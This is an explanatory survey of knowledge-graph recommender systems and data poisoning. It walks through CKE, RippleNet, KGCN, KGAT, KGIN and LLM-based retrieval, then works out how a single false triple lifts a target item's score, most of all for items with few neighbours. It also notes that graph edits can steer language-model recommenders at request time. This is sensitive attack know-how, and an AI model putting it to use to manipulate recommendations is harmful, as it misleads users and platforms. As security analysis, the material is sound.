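# Knowledge-graph recommender systems and poisoned entity and relation data

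## Recommenders, knowledge graphs and data poisoning

A recommender system ranks items, such as films, books or products, by how likely a user is to want them. A knowledge-graph recommender uses both interaction data, which record what users clicked, bought, watched or rated, and a knowledge graph, which is a set of facts about the items, such as who directed a film or which genre a book belongs to. In data poisoning, an attacker falsifies the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The best-known poisoning attack on recommenders uses fake user accounts with invented histories. An attacker can also poison a knowledge-graph recommender by falsifying facts in the graph, without touching the user data.

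### Interaction data and matrix factorisation

Researchers usually write interaction data as a matrix R with a row for each user and a column for each item. The cell for user u and item i holds the user's explicit feedback (a rating) or implicit feedback (a click or a play), or 0 if there is no record. Nearly all the cells are 0. Of the four standard datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prepared for experiments in *KG4RecEval*, even the fullest, a set of film ratings, is 97.3% empty.

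Matrix factorisation is the classic method for filling the gaps. It gives each user a list of d numbers, p_u, and each item a list of the same length, q_i. Such a list is an embedding. The score of an item for a user is the inner product of the two lists:

score(u, i) = p_u · q_i = p_u1 q_i1 + p_u2 q_i2 + … + p_ud q_id

Take a user with embedding (0.9, 0.1) and two films with embeddings (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9). The films score 0.75 and 0.27, so the system recommends the film with embedding (0.8, 0.3). Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to make the following sum small:

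Σ (r_ui − p_u · q_i)² + λ(‖P‖² + ‖Q‖²)

Here r_ui is the recorded interaction, P and Q contain all the user and item embeddings, and λ sets the weight of a penalty on large values. The designer chooses how many numbers an embedding has but not what they stand for. The textbook chapter *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that these numbers need not match any property a person would recognise.

False accounts can affect genuine users' recommendations because all users share the same item embeddings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) represents the attack as extra terms in the training sum, one for each invented interaction. Training then fits q_i, the embedding of item i, to both the real and invented terms, which shifts the item's score for every genuine user.

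### Facts about items

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, for example (Interstellar, belongs to, Science Fiction). Entities are the graph's nodes, and triples are its edges. A shop's catalogue is separate from the knowledge graph, so the designer also needs a link function, a table that matches each catalogue item to its entity. Zhang and colleagues point out that existing graphs mostly describe items and their features and contain little about users.

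In their example, a shopper has bought Cola. The graph connects both Cola and Sprite to the entity "soda", so a model can recommend Sprite even if few people have bought the two together. This is the graph's main attraction when interaction data are sparse. It matters most in a cold start, when a user or item has few or no recorded interactions and matrix factorisation has almost no data to fit. Guo, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Knowledge Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, add that the graph can help explain recommendations, here by letting the system show the shopper the link through "soda".

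The same design makes recommendations for a new item depend largely on its triples, true or false. But researchers disagree about how much models use the graph. When Zhang and colleagues removed or scrambled facts in the graph, accuracy often did not fall, even for cold-start users.

### Three kinds of model

Many newer recommenders still use the inner product but differ in where the embeddings come from. If the embeddings are free parameters, which training can set to any value, the model is matrix factorisation, as *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) explains. Other models compute an embedding partly from its neighbours in a graph. The terminology here is easy to confuse because there are two quite different graphs.

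| Kind of model | Data it learns from | What shapes an item's representation | What an attacker can falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | Interactions | The item's own embedding, fitted to the interactions | Interactions |
| Interaction-graph model | Interactions, drawn as a graph of users and items | Its own embedding, those of its users, and through them those of other items | Interactions |
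| Knowledge-graph recommender | Interactions and triples | Its own embedding and those of the entities to which its triples connect it | Interactions and triples |

"Graph-based recommender" can mean either an interaction-graph model or a knowledge-graph recommender. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, use the term for systems in which users and items are the nodes and interactions are the edges. An attack on such a system involves false clicks, so it provides no evidence about the effect of false facts. Some models make the distinction less clear by merging the two graphs. KGAT, a much-cited knowledge-graph recommender, puts users, items and other entities into a single graph and passes information along all the edges.

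To separate the effect of the knowledge graph from that of the architecture, Zhang and colleagues took ten knowledge-graph recommenders and replaced each graph with one that held only statements of the form "Mike interacted with Interstellar". The architecture stayed the same and interactions became its only input, so any difference in accuracy comes from the change of graph.

### Poisoning and evasion

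NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning from evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data. Evasion happens after deployment, when the model is fixed and the attacker changes the data it reads. For a recommender, evasion could mean altering one user's history to change that user's recommendations, or editing the graph behind a model that looks up an item's neighbours each time it computes a score.

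Poisoning is the harder problem for the attacker, because the false data act only through a training run that has yet to take place. Researchers write it as one optimisation inside another:

choose false data D′ to minimise L_attack(θ*), where θ* minimises L_rec(D, D′)

L_rec is the recommender's ordinary training loss on the genuine data D and the false data D′, and θ* is the resulting set of trained parameters. L_attack is low when the attack succeeds, for instance when the chosen item outscores the others for most users. In principle, each candidate D′ requires retraining the recommender, so most published attacks approximate this step.

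Much of the recommender literature defines poisoning so that D′ consists of user accounts, although the formula does not require this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* describes poisoning as the injection of fake users. It also lists changes to item descriptions among the possible manipulations and notes that most attack research had dealt with interactions. Poisoning a knowledge-graph recommender can mean a fake-user attack on the interaction data or graph poisoning, the deliberate addition, deletion or alteration of triples.

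KGAttack uses a knowledge graph to choose which items its fake users should click. It does not falsify any of the graph's triples, though its name could suggest that it does.

### Aims, knowledge and budget

An attacker may want to promote an item, demote one, or degrade the whole service. Wang and colleagues associate promotion and demotion with vendors, who care about their own products and their rivals', and degradation with competitors of the platform. A targeted attack can be harder to notice than general degradation, since the rest of each user's list may look normal.

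What an experiment proves depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the training data, the architecture and the parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* considers this unrealistic in practice but useful to researchers for finding the worst case. A grey-box attacker has part of this, often public data such as Amazon ratings, and uses it to train a surrogate for the real model and develop the attack on that. A black-box attacker has access to neither the model nor its data and typically learns by querying the system and observing its recommendations.

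Papers do not use these labels consistently. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes its setting as black-box, but its attacker can read part of the training data, which makes the setting grey-box by the survey's definitions. It is safer to check what the attacker could read than to rely on the label.

Attackers also have a budget, which in fake-user attacks is the number of accounts and the number of items each account interacts with. Wang and colleagues think researchers set this budget too high, because a common allowance, fake users amounting to 1% of the original dataset, would be a considerable expense for a real attacker. *Spattack* (2025) raises a related objection to attacks that need the full interaction history, since platforms often keep such data private. This objection is weaker for graph poisoning where the facts come from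 a public source. The budget in graph poisoning is a number of triples, and there is no fixed way to equate a false triple with a fake account, so comparing the two attacks at "1%" may mean comparing very different amounts of work.

*Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey, divides the field into malicious attacks and natural noise, meaning errors that no attacker caused. Experiments on knowledge graphs divide similarly. Some simulate attacks, while others randomly replace or delete triples without targeting a particular item. Random corruption spreads the damage over the whole graph, so a model that withstands a lot of it may still be vulnerable to a few triples that an attacker has chosen to affect one item.

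### Accuracy and exposure

To measure accuracy, the experimenter hides some of each user's interactions during training and then checks how high the model ranks the hidden items. Suppose a user's hidden items are *Arrival* and *Big*, and the model ranks five films in the order *Heat*, *Arrival*, *Alien*, *Big*, *Jaws*. With the list cut off at k = 3, the common metrics are as follows.

- Hit ratio at k is the share of users with at least one hidden item in their top k. *Arrival* is in the top three, so this user counts as 1.
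- MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, averages 1/rank of the best-placed hidden item over all users. Here that is 1/2 = 0.5.
- NDCG at k, the normalised discounted cumulative gain, adds up 1/log₂(rank + 1) for the hidden items in the top k and divides by the highest sum possible. Here that is 0.631/1.631 = 0.387.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of pairs of a hidden and a non-hidden item in which the hidden one ranks higher. Here that is 3 pairs of 6, or 0.5.

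If an attacker promotes *Jaws* so that it swaps places with *Alien* after retraining, the order becomes *Heat*, *Arrival*, *Jaws*, *Big*, *Alien*. All four figures stay the same because the hidden films have not moved, but *Jaws* has entered the top three, which was the attacker's goal. A promotion can therefore succeed without changing accuracy metrics at all. A corrupted graph can also lower accuracy without giving any chosen item an advantage.

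Detecting promotion requires measuring the target item's exposure, for instance the share of users whose top k recommendations include it. This measure is also called hit ratio. Zhang and colleagues use "hit" to mean that the recommender recovered an item the user liked, whereas Wang and colleagues define an attack's hit ratio as the exposure rate of the target items. In the example, the accuracy version is 1 before and after the attack, while the exposure version rises from 0 to 1.

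The length of the ranked list also matters. Zhang and colleagues ranked each hidden item against 50 randomly drawn items that the user had not rated. An MRR of 0.7 is much easier to reach in this test than in a ranking of the full catalogue.

### The datasets that recur

Four public datasets turn up again and again in this research. The sizes below are those of the versions that Zhang and colleagues used.

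| Dataset | Contents | Users | Items | Interactions | Triples | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Film ratings from 1 to 5 | 6,038 | 3,498 | 573,637 | 378,151 | 97.28% |
| Last.FM | Listening histories from an online music service | 1,872 | 3,846 | 21,173 | 15,518 | 99.71% |
| Book-Crossing | Book ratings from 0 to 10 by members of a readers' community | 17,860 | 14,910 | 69,873 | 151,500 | 99.97% |
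| Amazon-Books | Book reviews and product details from Amazon | 20,474 | 4,553 | 253,726 | 46,522 | 99.73% |

Other researchers filter the same sources differently, so two papers that report results "on MovieLens" may not have used the same data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, kept only the MovieLens ratings of 4 and 5.

The ratio of interactions to triples also varies widely across datasets. MovieLens-1M has about 95 interactions per user and fewer triples than interactions, while Book-Crossing has about four interactions per user and more than twice as many triples as interactions. If a model relies more on its graph when interactions are sparse, false triples should do more harm on Book-Crossing than on MovieLens-1M, and results from one dataset may not carry over to the other.

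## How entity and relation embeddings are learned from neighbours

The way a triple affects an item's score partly determines how much a recommender depends on its knowledge graph. Early designs learned entity embeddings with a separate objective and added them to matrix factorisation. Most later designs compute a user's or an item's representation from neighbouring entities, so training on clicks and ratings also adjusts the embeddings of directors, genres and authors. Some designs from 2025 give a language model selected triples as text.

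### TransE and the margin loss

In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE, a method for predicting missing facts in a knowledge graph. It gives each entity and each relation an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts these embeddings so that, for each triple in the graph,

h + r ≈ t

where h, r and t are the embeddings of the head, the relation and the tail. For the triple (Avatar, directed by, James Cameron), adding the numbers for "directed by" to those for *Avatar* should give roughly the numbers for James Cameron. An entity has the same embedding whether it is the head of a triple or the tail.

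The distance d(h + r, t) measures how badly a triple fits. Making this distance small for every recorded triple is not enough, because a model could do so by giving all entities the same embedding and all relations a row of zeros. Bordes and colleagues therefore compare each recorded triple with a corrupted one, a copy in which a random entity replaces either the head or the tail. The loss is

L = Σ [γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′)]₊

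where (h′, r, t′) is the corrupted triple, the margin γ is a positive number, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the corrupted triple's distance exceeds the recorded triple's distance by at least γ.

Suppose *Avatar* has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), "directed by" has (0.2, −0.8) and James Cameron has (1, 0). Then h + r is (0.8, 0), which is 0.2 away from Cameron. If the corrupted triple has Christopher Nolan, at (0, 1), as the director, its distance is 1.28, and with γ = 1 the loss is 0. If it has Kathryn Bigelow, at (0.8, 0.6), the distance is 0.6 and the loss is 1 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. Training then changes the embeddings slightly so that Cameron is nearer to h + r and Bigelow is farther away. The entity embeddings all have length 1, which TransE requires because training could otherwise lower the loss just by making them longer.

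Since the loss depends only on the gap between two distances, it can reach 0 while a recorded triple still fits badly. With γ = 1, the loss is 0 when the recorded triple has a distance of 3 and the corrupted triple a distance of 4. Later researchers experimented with the margin. *Adaptive Margin Ranking Loss* (2019) proposes a version for TransE in which the designer sets only the centre of the margin, and training widens the margin until it converges.

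The training loss does not depend on whether a triple is true. A recorded triple counts as a positive example even if it is false, and a corrupted triple counts as a negative example even if it happens to be true. Bordes and colleagues removed known facts from the corrupted triples when they tested the model, but the training loss has no such correction.

TransE is useful for a recommender because it gives similar embeddings to films with facts in common. If *Avatar* (a) and *Titanic* (b) both have James Cameron (t) as their director (r), then a + r ≈ t and b + r ≈ t, so a ≈ b. If a + r and b + r are each within ε of t, the triangle inequality puts the two films within 2ε of each other. This is also a weakness, because the objective pushes all of a director's films together, however different they are.

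### CKE

CKE (Collaborative Knowledge base Embedding) is a recommender from 2016 that trains matrix factorisation together with an objective of this kind. It uses TransR, a variant of TransE with a separate matrix W_r for each relation. The model multiplies the entity embeddings by this matrix before comparing them:

g(h, r, t) = ‖W_r e_h + e_r − W_r e_t‖²

Here e_h, e_r and e_t are the embeddings of the head, relation and tail, and a low g means a good fit. The embeddings of two films with the same director now need to be close only after multiplication by the "directed by" matrix, so they can still differ somewhat in other respects.

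The full CKE also uses embeddings of an item's text and images, but later papers usually compare their models with a version that has only the graph component. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Intents behind Interactions with Knowledge Graph for Recommendation*, describe it, the item's entity embedding e_i takes the place of the free item embedding q_i:

score(u, i) = p_u · e_i

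In outline, training minimises

L_rec + λ_KG L_KG + λ‖Θ‖²

L_rec measures the error on the interactions, and L_KG measures how poorly the recorded triples fit compared with corrupted ones. Θ stands for all the parameters, and λ_KG and λ are weights the designer chooses. Each item's embedding is a compromise between its users' choices and the facts about it. The director's embedding does not appear in the score, so it affects recommendations only because L_KG ties it to e_i during training.

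Experiments have given mixed results on whether the extra objective helps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Graph Convolutional Networks for Recommender Systems*, found that CKE had a lower AUC than plain matrix factorisation on MovieLens-20M (0.924 against 0.963) and Last.FM (0.744 against 0.769), and about the same on Book-Crossing. In 2021, Wang, Huang and colleagues found that CKE was slightly better than matrix factorisation on all three datasets they used. The largest gain was on Amazon-Book, where recall at 20, the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 20, rose from 0.1300 to 0.1342. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave the triple loss a weight of 0.1 on every dataset, while Wang, Huang and colleagues searched for the best weight between 0.00001 and 0.1.

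### RippleNet

In CKE, triples shape the embeddings during training but are not used to compute the score. *RippleNet* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does use triples in scoring. It builds a user's embedding from triples about the items in the user's history.

Take a user who has watched *Forrest Gump*. The user's 1-hop ripple set contains every triple whose head is *Forrest Gump*, such as those that give Robert Zemeckis as its director and Tom Hanks as its star. The 2-hop ripple set contains every triple whose head is one of those tails, such as a triple from Tom Hanks to *Cast Away*. In general,

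S_u^k = all triples (h, r, t) with h in E_u^(k−1)

where E_u^0 is the set of the user's past items and E_u^k is the set of tails in S_u^k.

The model follows triples only from head to tail, so an entity that is never a head, such as the year 2004, ends the path. If the graph contains (Tom Hanks, starred in, Forrest Gump) but not the reverse triple, the model cannot use that fact to get from a user who has watched *Forrest Gump* to Tom Hanks.

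To score a candidate item with embedding v, RippleNet gives each triple in the 1-hop set a weight:

p_i = exp(vᵀR_i h_i) / Σ exp(vᵀR h)

The sum in the denominator covers all the triples in the set. Here a relation's embedding is a matrix, R_i, and vᵀR_i h_i is a single number that expresses how similar the candidate is to the head with respect to that relation. *Forrest Gump* and *Cast Away* can be similar with respect to their star and dissimilar with respect to their genre. The formula is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The model then computes a weighted sum of the tails' embeddings:

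o_u^1 = Σ p_i t_i

It repeats both steps on the 2-hop set, using o_u^1 in place of v to get o_u^2, and continues up to H hops. The user's embedding is the sum u = o_u^1 + … + o_u^H. The predicted click probability is σ(uᵀv), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The formula for p_i does not include the tail's embedding t_i, so two stars of *Forrest Gump* get the same weight, as would someone the graph wrongly lists as a star. Triples directly shape only the user's side of the inner product, because the candidate's embedding v is a free parameter, as in matrix factorisation.

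RippleNet keeps a loss on the triples as well. Besides the error on clicks and a penalty on large values, its training loss contains

(λ₂/2) Σ_r ‖I_r − EᵀRE‖²

For each relation r, I_r is a table with a 1 for every pair of entities that the graph connects by r and a 0 for every other pair. E contains all the entity embeddings. The term is small when the embeddings reproduce the graph. The full table is too large to process at every step, so training uses random samples of recorded and unrecorded triples.

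Wang and colleagues first checked whether closeness in the graph is related to what people choose. In a million random item pairs from each of three datasets, items with a user in common shared more neighbours in the graph than other pairs did. The difference shrank as they counted more distant neighbours, because almost any two items share some neighbours several hops away. Larger ripple sets did not always help. On Book-Crossing, AUC rose to 0.726 with 16 triples per hop, then fell to 0.711 with 64.

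### KGCN

The knowledge graph convolutional network, or KGCN, uses neighbour aggregation on the item's side. It is the model that Wang and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper. To score item v for user u, it first computes how much each relation matters to that user:

π_r^u = u · r

where u and r are the embeddings of the user and the relation. One user may choose films for their stars and another for their genre, so the same relation can have a high value for one and a low value for the other. A softmax over the item's neighbours turns these values into weights, and the model takes the weighted sum of the neighbours' embeddings:

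π̃_e = exp(π_r(e)^u) / Σ exp(π_r(e′)^u)

v_N = Σ π̃_e e

Here r(e) is the relation that connects neighbour e to the item, and the sum in the denominator covers all the neighbours e′ that the model uses.

Suppose a film has a director with embedding (1, 0), a genre with (0, 1) and a star with (1, 1). For a user whose relation values are 2 for "director", 1 for "genre" and 0 for "star", the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the weighted sum is (0.755, 0.335). For a user with the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights are reversed and the sum is (0.755, 0.910). The same film therefore has different representations for the two users. The tail's identity doesn't affect its weight here either, so if a film has three stars, they always get equal weights.

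Finally, the model combines the weighted sum with the item's own embedding. The version that did best overall adds the two, multiplies the result by a trained matrix and applies a nonlinear function.

#### Sampling and stacking

Some entities have thousands of neighbours. To keep the amount of computation predictable, KGCN samples a fixed number K of each entity's neighbours, all with equal probability. Wang and colleagues used K = 4 for MovieLens-20M and K = 8 for Book-Crossing and Last.FM. If an entity has 40 neighbours and K is 4, each neighbour has a one in ten chance of being sampled, and those left out are not used in the computation. If an entity has fewer than K neighbours, its sample can include the same neighbour more than once. Unlike RippleNet, KGCN ignores the direction of triples.

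The first layer mixes each entity's embedding with those of its neighbours. A second layer repeats this on the results, which brings in entities two hops away. With K = 4 and two layers, a film's representation draws on 4 immediate neighbours and up to 16 entities at the second hop.

Book-Crossing was much more sensitive to these choices than MovieLens-20M, which has far more interactions per user. As K went from 2 to 64, AUC varied between 0.680 and 0.736 on Book-Crossing, peaking at K = 8, but stayed between 0.977 and 0.979 on MovieLens-20M. This is consistent with the idea that the graph matters more when interactions are sparse. With four layers, AUC fell to 0.547 on Book-Crossing and 0.514 on MovieLens-20M, close to the 0.5 of a random ordering. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to noise from distant entities.

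#### How interactions train the entities

KGCN has no loss on the triples. It learns entity embeddings entirely from interactions, and a simplified one-layer version, without the trained matrix and the nonlinear function, shows how:

score(u, v) = u · (v + Σ π̃_e e) = u · v + Σ π̃_e (u · e)

If the weights are treated as constants, the gradient of the score with respect to a neighbour's embedding e is π̃_e u. So when training raises a film's score for someone who watched it, it moves the director's embedding towards that user's embedding, in proportion to the director's weight. The director's other films use the same embedding, so their scores for this user tend to rise too. A film with few viewers can therefore benefit from what people watched elsewhere in the graph.

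When Wang and colleagues removed the user-specific weights and treated all neighbours alike, AUC fell from 0.738 to 0.722 on Book-Crossing and from 0.794 to 0.774 on Last.FM, but only from 0.978 to 0.975 on MovieLens-20M.

### KGAT

KGAT, the knowledge graph attention network (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), combines a loss on the triples with neighbour aggregation. It puts interactions and facts into a single graph by representing each interaction as a triple (user, Interact, item). Users then have neighbours too, and the model computes their representations in the same way as those of items, directors and genres. The graph contains each relation in both directions, such as "actor of" and "acted by".

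KGAT measures the fit of a triple with the TransR formula g(h, r, t) given above for CKE. Its loss on the triples is

L_KG = Σ −ln σ(g(h, r, t′) − g(h, r, t))

where t′ is a random entity that does not form a recorded triple with h and r. Like the margin loss of TransE, it is small when the corrupted triple fits much worse than the recorded one.

The attention formula, which decides how much each neighbour contributes, uses the same embeddings:

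π(h, r, t) = (W_r e_t)ᵀ tanh(W_r e_h + e_r)

Tanh maps each number to the range from −1 to 1. A softmax over all the triples with head h then turns the values of π into weights. Unlike in RippleNet and KGCN, the formula includes the tail's embedding, so two stars of the same film can have different weights.

TransR places the tail of a well-fitting triple near the point given by the expression inside tanh, so tails that fit well generally get more attention. Suppose this point is (1, −0.5). A tail that W_r maps exactly there gets a value of 0.99, and one mapped to (−1, 0.5) gets −0.99. If they are the only two neighbours, their weights are 88% and 12%. But the value also grows with the length of the tail's vector. A tail mapped to (2, −1) fits worse than one mapped to (1, −0.5), yet its value is 1.99. A high attention weight therefore doesn't reliably show that a triple fits, let alone that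 it is true.

The model next computes the weighted sum of the neighbours' embeddings, e_N, and combines it with the entity's own embedding:

e_h^(1) = LeakyReLU(W₁(e_h + e_N)) + LeakyReLU(W₂(e_h ⊙ e_N))

W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The product e_h ⊙ e_N makes the result depend on how similar the entity is to its neighbours. Wang and colleagues used three such layers in the main experiments, with outputs of 64, 32 and 16 numbers. For each user and item, KGAT joins the original 64-number embedding and the three outputs into one vector of 176 numbers. It then scores a user-item pair by the inner product of their vectors.

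KGAT tolerates depth better than KGCN, possibly because it keeps the original embedding and the outputs of the early layers available, whereas KGCN scores an item using only the last layer's output. Going from one layer to four raised KGAT's recall at 20 on Amazon-Book from 0.1393 to 0.1503.

#### Alternating the two losses

For interactions, KGAT uses the Bayesian personalised ranking loss:

L_CF = Σ −ln σ(ŷ(u, i) − ŷ(u, j))

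Here ŷ is the predicted score, i is an item that user u has interacted with, and j is a randomly chosen item that u has no recorded interaction with. The loss falls as the score for i increases relative to the score for j.

Training alternates between the two losses. One step takes a batch of recorded and corrupted triples and updates the embeddings to fit the recorded triples better than the corrupted ones. The next takes a batch of interactions, computes the scores through all the layers, and updates the parameters to improve the ranking. Both recorded facts and users' choices therefore change a director's embedding. Triples that fit better also tend to get more attention, which changes how strongly the interactions affect their embeddings.

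Removing the triple loss or attention lowered recall only slightly. With one layer, recall at 20 on Amazon-Book was 0.1393 for the complete model, 0.1380 without the triple loss, 0.1377 with equal weights in place of attention, and 0.1367 with both changes. Most of the accuracy on this dataset therefore came from other parts of the model. Even with both changes, the model still aggregated neighbours from the graph, so these figures do not measure the value of the graph's facts.

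This version of Amazon-Book has about 2.56 million triples, three for every interaction, whereas the version Zhang and colleagues used has far fewer triples than interactions. Wang and colleagues took the facts from Freebase, a public knowledge graph, and matched books to entities by title. They dropped infrequent entities, using a threshold of ten, and relations with fewer than 50 triples. This filtering would have excluded a new entity with only a few triples from the training data.

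### KGIN

In KGCN and KGAT, a relation affects how much a neighbour contributes, but the contribution itself is the neighbour's embedding. The knowledge graph-based intent network, KGIN, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, makes the relation part of the content. It computes an item's first-layer representation as

e_i^(1) = (1/|N_i|) Σ e_r ⊙ e_v

where the sum covers the item's triples (i, r, v) and |N_i| is their number. Quentin Tarantino thus contributes one vector to *Django Unchained* as its director and a different one as a member of its cast. KGIN has no attention over an item's neighbours, so every triple has the same share, 1/|N_i|.

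Stacking layers produces relational paths. An entity s two hops from the item contributes

e_r1 ⊙ e_r2 ⊙ e_s / (|N_i| |N_m|)

where m is the entity in between, and r1 and r2 are the relations along the path. If the item has 4 triples and m has 50, the factor is 1/200. A fact about a well-connected entity therefore has only a small influence on any one item through a given path.

On the user's side, KGIN replaces the single relation "Interact" with a few intents, which represent reasons for choosing an item. Each intent is a trained mixture of the graph's relations:

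e_p = Σ_r α(r, p) e_r

The weights α(r, p) come from a softmax and are the same for all users. On Amazon-Book, two relations about the genre of plays had the highest weights in one intent. The model computes a user's representation from the items in the user's history, with more weight on the intents that match the user's embedding. An extra loss term keeps the intents from becoming too similar. KGIN has no loss on the triples, so it learns both entity and relation embeddings from interactions.

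Relations mattered more in KGIN than attention did in KGAT. Removing both intents and relations lowered KGIN's recall at 20 on Amazon-Book from 0.1687 to 0.1518, while removing only intents lowered it to 0.1627. Using a graph did not always improve recommendations in the same experiments. On a dataset of fashion outfits from Alibaba, plain matrix factorisation had a recall of 0.1095, compared with 0.1030 for KGAT and 0.1147 for KGIN. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra nonlinear steps in KGAT and similar models make training harder. They also note that the Freebase facts for Amazon-Book include relations irrelevant to what people read. Later models such as KGCL and DiffKG address this problem by filtering the graph.

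### Language models that read triples

A large language model can recommend items from a written description of a user's history. In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate program called the retriever first selects relevant material from a database and adds it to the request. *Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) uses a knowledge graph as the database. The language model receives a description of the task and the user's past items, and picks an item from a list of candidates. The model is frozen (its parameters do not change), so any new facts about the items have to come from the graph at the time of the request.

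*KERAG_R* (2025) describes a system that puts the retrieved triples into the prompt. Its retriever is a graph attention network, which gives each neighbour j of item i the weight

α_ij = exp(LeakyReLU(βᵀ[Wh_i ‖ We_j])) / Σ_k exp(LeakyReLU(βᵀ[Wh_i ‖ We_k]))

Here h_i and e_j are the embeddings of the item and the neighbour, W is a trained matrix, β is a trained vector, and ‖ joins two vectors end to end. The sum covers all the item's neighbours k. Unlike KGAT's formula, this one does not contain the relation. The retriever trains on pairs from recorded triples as positive examples and pairs without a recorded triple as negative ones, so a false triple in the graph would again count as a positive example.

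For each user, the retriever selects the Q most relevant triples about the items in the user's history. A prompt might then state that *Interstellar* is a science fiction film and that Christopher Nolan directed it. The system also trains the language model further on such prompts, so retrieved triples can influence the model's parameters as well as its input.

Earlier designs combine many triples into one vector. In a prompt-based design, the language model receives only the triples that the retriever selects, each as a separate statement, and can also draw on what it learned in its original training. If the retriever reads an up-to-date graph, attackers can use evasion as well as poisoning.

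### Where a triple enters each design

In the table, "loss on triples" means a separate term in training.

| Design | Loss on triples | Aggregation | Attention weights | Retrieved context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKE (2016) | Yes, TransR | No | No | No |
| RippleNet (2018) | Yes, reconstruction of the graph | Tails form the user's embedding | Depend on the candidate item, head and relation | No |
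| KGCN (2019) | No | Sampled neighbours form part of the item's representation | Depend on the user and relation | No |
| KGAT (2019) | Yes, TransR | Neighbours form part of every user's, item's and entity's representation | Depend on the head, relation and tail | No |
| KGIN (2021) | No | Products of relation and tail embeddings form the item's representation | None over an item's triples, which have equal shares | No |
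| KERAG_R (2025) | Yes, in training the retriever | In the retriever | In the retriever, depend on the item and neighbour | Yes, selected triples in the prompt |

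## How one false triple can change a recommendation

When a recommender aggregates neighbours, a false triple adds one more embedding to an average. If the trained parameters stay fixed, simple algebra gives the change in the item's score. The easiest case is a one-layer KGCN without its trained matrix and nonlinear function:

score(u, v) = u · (v + m)

Here u is the user's embedding, v is the item's own embedding, and m is the average of its neighbours' embeddings.

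### The shift from one extra neighbour

Suppose an item has n neighbours with equal weights, and a false triple connects it to another entity with embedding x. The new average is

(nm + x)/(n + 1) = m + (x − m)/(n + 1)

The average shifts by (x − m)/(n + 1), and the score changes by u · (x − m)/(n + 1). Low-degree items are therefore the most exposed. The average moves a third of the way from m to x for an item with two true triples, but only 1/21 of the way for an item with 20.

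If an item has n true triples whose entity embeddings average m, adding k false triples that lead to entities with the same embedding x shifts the average by k(x − m)/(n + k). An attacker needs n/2 false triples to move the average a third of the way to x, so an item with two true triples takes one false triple and an item with 20 takes ten.

*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) describes the same weakness in terms of robust statistics. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far. For an average of many values it is practically 0, because one sufficiently extreme value is enough. But an attacker who adds a triple can't choose an arbitrary x, only one of the embeddings that training has produced. Geisler and colleagues accept that real attacks are bounded in this way. Still, in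 one attack they examined on a graph neural network, false neighbours moved the aggregate outside the region spanned by the true ones when only about 25% of all neighbours were false.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user has the embedding (1, 0), and a film has (0.2, 0.6). The film's two neighbours have the embeddings (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5), which average (0.2, 0.7). Only the first coordinate matters to this user, so the film's score is 0.2 from its own embedding plus 0.2 from the neighbours' average, or 0.40. An attacker then adds a false triple that connects the film to an entity with the embedding (1.5, 0.1).

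| Model and neighbours | Weight of the false neighbour | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two true neighbours, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 20 true neighbours with the same average, equal weights | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Two true neighbours, false relation weighted e to 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 20 true neighbours, false relation weighted e to 1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Matrix factorisation | None | 0.20 | 0.20 |

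The matrix factorisation score stays at 0.20 because it uses only the film's own embedding. If a competing film scores 0.60 in the knowledge-graph recommender, then at either weight the false triple lifts the film with two neighbours above it but leaves the film with 20 neighbours below it.

The same triple can have the opposite effect for another user. For a user with embedding (0, 1), the two-neighbour film's score falls from 1.30 to 1.10 because the false neighbour has a low second coordinate. A promotion therefore works best on users whose embeddings resemble that of the false neighbour.

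The rows with a weight of e to 1 (about 2.72 to 1) use KGCN's softmax. If the user's value for the false triple's relation is 1 higher than for the other relations, the false neighbour's share is e/(e + n) instead of 1/(n + 1). If it is 1 lower, the two-neighbour film scores only 0.60. However high the weight, the score cannot exceed 1.70, which is the score when the false neighbour replaces the true ones entirely.

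*Knowledge-aware Graph Neural Networks with Label Smoothness Regularization for Recommender Systems* (2019) makes this dependence on the user explicit by turning the knowledge graph into a separate weighted graph for each user. In such a model, an attacker can target a group of users by choosing a relation for the false triple that the model weights heavily for them.

### Degrees in the standard datasets

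Wang and colleagues tested KGCN on datasets that give an idea of typical values of n. They selected triples whose head is a catalogue item, so dividing the number of triples by the number of items gives the average per item.

| Dataset | Triples per item | Share of one added triple at that degree | Triples per relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-20M | 29.5 | 3.3% | 15,609 |
| Last.FM | 4.0 | 19.9% | 259 |
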